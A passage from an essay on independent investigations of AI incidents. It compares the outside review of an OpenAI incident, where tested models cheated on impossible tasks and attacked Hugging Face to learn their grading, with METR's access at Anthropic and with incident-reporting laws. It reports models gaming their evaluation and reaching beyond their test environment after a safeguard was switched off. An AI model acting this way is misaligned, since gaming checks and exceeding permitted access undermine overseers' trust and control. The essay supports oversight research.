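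Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments" on July 7, without saying who approved it or what that person knew. They also relay OpenAI's assurance that the researchers were missing no critical steps between June 26 and July 6, a period that includes the June 27 alert. OpenAI probably meant steps taken by the models, and the researchers had no remit to ask about steps taken by anyone else.

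The outside investigators spoke with nine people at OpenAI, but all nine were researchers investigating the incident, and the conversations were about the models and the data. The investigators therefore could not establish why on-call staff had let the test continue.

The seventh question, which OpenAI had requested, came closest to a process cause. The researchers found that many of the test's tasks (30% to 40%, by its creators' estimate) were impossible to solve in the intended way, and that this drove models to look for ways to cheat. They also noted that, for these tests, OpenAI had deliberately switched off a safeguard that they thought would probably have blocked many of the models' actions. This raises the question of who decided to run tens of thousands of models on such tasks without the safeguard, and whether anyone objected. The report gets a 4 for technical detail and a 1 for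 process, the same scores as OpenAI's technical report.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report lacked reflection on "decision making and safety culture". He was far more impressed by the outside report, but it was not allowed to cover those subjects.

### The case for the precedent

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and they have a good case, since no US law required OpenAI to let them in. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* similarly notes that OpenAI's own disclosures went further than they had to. The company shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, including the models' raw reasoning.

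Each draft of the researchers' report described what was missing from the data, and each time OpenAI invited them back and shared more. Companies don't usually help critics make a better case. In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, one commenter thought the inquiry surprisingly limited but gave OpenAI credit for the extra visits, and suggested that it may have been protecting research secrets about the main model. That would explain many of the limits on data, but not why the June 27 alert was left out, since OpenAI disclosed that itself.

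The inquiry also corrected the belief, shared by Platformer and most people, that the models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The researchers found that the models could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to find out how they would be graded. This is a technical finding, but it shows that a company's first explanation can be wrong in an important way even when the company isn't hiding anything.

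OpenAI agreed from the start that the researchers could publish the scope and terms of their work. Readers can therefore see which questions the work didn't cover, which they can't do with an ordinary postmortem.

The arrangement's main weakness is that it depends on goodwill. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, although the researchers reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they marked. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. In a footnote, the researchers admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator wouldn't have this worry, because Uber can't decline the next investigation.

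Jackson and Ford object that the company with the most to lose chose both the investigators and what they saw. This is true, and the researchers partly agree. Cotra has argued that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite them in or share data voluntarily. OpenAI later dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact, for reasons that remain in dispute, which shows another way such an arrangement is fragile.

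### METR's proposal and its agreement with Anthropic

METR had proposed how to investigate AI incidents the day before its researchers first went to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which their models acted against people's intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

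However, METR mostly uses "root cause" to mean the motives that led a model to misbehave and how training produced them. It would also ask which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes would work. Investigators who took this approach could find that a training run had rewarded cheating and never ask who approved the run. So OpenAI isn't entirely to blame for the narrow scope there. METR's expertise is in models, and someone would still need to add questions about managers to its ideal investigation.

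Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in September 2026, is broader in some ways. It covers the incidents in which Claude models reached outside organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and said its employees would be free to share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

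Access to employees is the most important difference. The open question about process is who should have checked the internet connection before the tests began, which an employee could answer but a model's transcripts are unlikely to show. It is less clear whether METR will ask, because the announced terms describe what METR may see but not which questions it must answer.

METR doesn't seem to have published its findings by early December. The list of updates on its site on November 23 didn't mention the Anthropic incidents, but this is weak evidence because the list also left out the August report on OpenAI. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November, so the two organizations may have extended the work, or METR may still be writing.

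METR has since published other work on Anthropic, and the terms of its reviews are changing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's view of its own risks. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

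A company that loses the veto still has considerable control. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. The concern about competitors justifies withholding technical secrets fairly well, but it would be much harder to apply to the name of the team that should have tested an internet connection. If the report on the incidents omits that name, readers will have reason to ask why.

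Congress may eventually question AI companies more directly. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a letter in which Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate. He sent 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due on October 1. A congressional investigation can be partisan, but Congress, unlike METR, can issue subpoenas.

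### What companies must report by law

New reporting laws could in principle make companies explain their decisions. So far they ask for little of the kind.

Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The developer must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to give any cause, so it could comply with a single paragraph, and a cautious lawyer would advise it to disclose no more than that.

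The public doesn't see these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the details. The definition of a reportable incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and risks of catastrophe. An update that makes a chatbot flatter people, or a prompt that makes it praise Hitler, would probably not qualify.

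New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It requires much the same basic facts about an incident and doesn't specifically require companies to explain the decisions behind it. A new office in the state's financial regulator will publish its own annual reports, which may be informative but won't show the public what each company wrote.

The EU's code of practice goes further. Signatories have to describe the chain of events that led to a serious incident and provide a root cause analysis, which should cover the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards. A company could include a manager's decision in the chain of events, but it could also write a complete technical analysis without mentioning that decision. Signatories also commit to defining who is responsible for serious risks. The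 EU's AI Office could compare those responsibilities with what happened in an incident, and might notice a missing owner that the company hadn't mentioned. The public couldn't make that comparison, because these reports aren't published either.

Companies also keep some discretion over how deeply they investigate incidents. Under OpenAI's framework for complying with the California and EU rules, its response teams determine the "root cause, scope, and impact" of an incident, and the company "may" hold a retrospective afterward "if needed".

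Under the reporting laws, companies send officials a short account that is kept from the public, whereas the NTSB does its own investigations and publishes the results. Confidential reporting has advantages, since a company might be franker with an official than with its customers, but it works best when the form includes questions about the company's decisions.

### Did severity make the difference?

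| Inquiry | Who set the scope | Access to evidence | Technical | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | NASA at first, then largely the board | NASA's records and confidential interviews | 4 | 4 |
| Uber | The NTSB | Legal powers, including subpoenas | 4 | 3 |
| Cruise | Cruise | The company's records and 88 interviews | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with the researchers | Data and interviews that OpenAI agreed to provide | 4 | 1 |

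In these four cases, whether a report covers a company's decisions seems to depend more on the questions investigators worked on than on who they were. Cruise picked and paid its own investigators, who wrote at length about decisions because the company had asked about them. OpenAI's investigators were unpaid and willing to criticize it, but their questions were about models.

The difference in depth may reflect how severe the incidents were rather than who investigated them. The three older inquiries followed two fatal accidents and a very serious injury, while nobody died in the Hugging Face incident. Severe accidents attract money, time and political attention, and investigators with seven months will find more than those with six days.

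Severity probably explains much of the difference. It explains why the Columbia board had a large staff and why Cruise was desperate enough to publish its lawyers' report. The selection of cases makes the problem worse, because people remember inquiries that found something dramatic.

But severe harm doesn't guarantee a deep inquiry. Families have blamed ChatGPT for several deaths, a claim OpenAI disputes, and no independent body has published an investigation of how the company tested and released the model. The families are relying on lawsuits and newspaper reports. If they had blamed an aircraft for the deaths, the NTSB would have started investigating without waiting for a lawsuit.

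A deep inquiry doesn't always need a casualty either. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four other airliners were waiting, but it climbed away in time. The NTSB investigated and criticized the pilots' mistakes, the way pilots received notice of a closed runway, and Canada's rest rules for reserve pilots. The case doesn't fully answer the objection, because a collision could have killed hundreds of people. But the Hugging Face incident was also alarming mainly because of what might have happened.

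METR's report on the Anthropic incidents could be a better comparison. As at OpenAI, the incidents involved models in security tests and nobody was hurt, but METR has more time and its investigators can talk to employees about confidential matters. If the report explains who was supposed to check the test environment and why they didn't, it will show that investigators with enough access and a broad enough scope can explain failures in a company's process without a disaster having occurred. A report that covers only Claude's reasoning would be harder to interpret, because METR might not have asked about the process.
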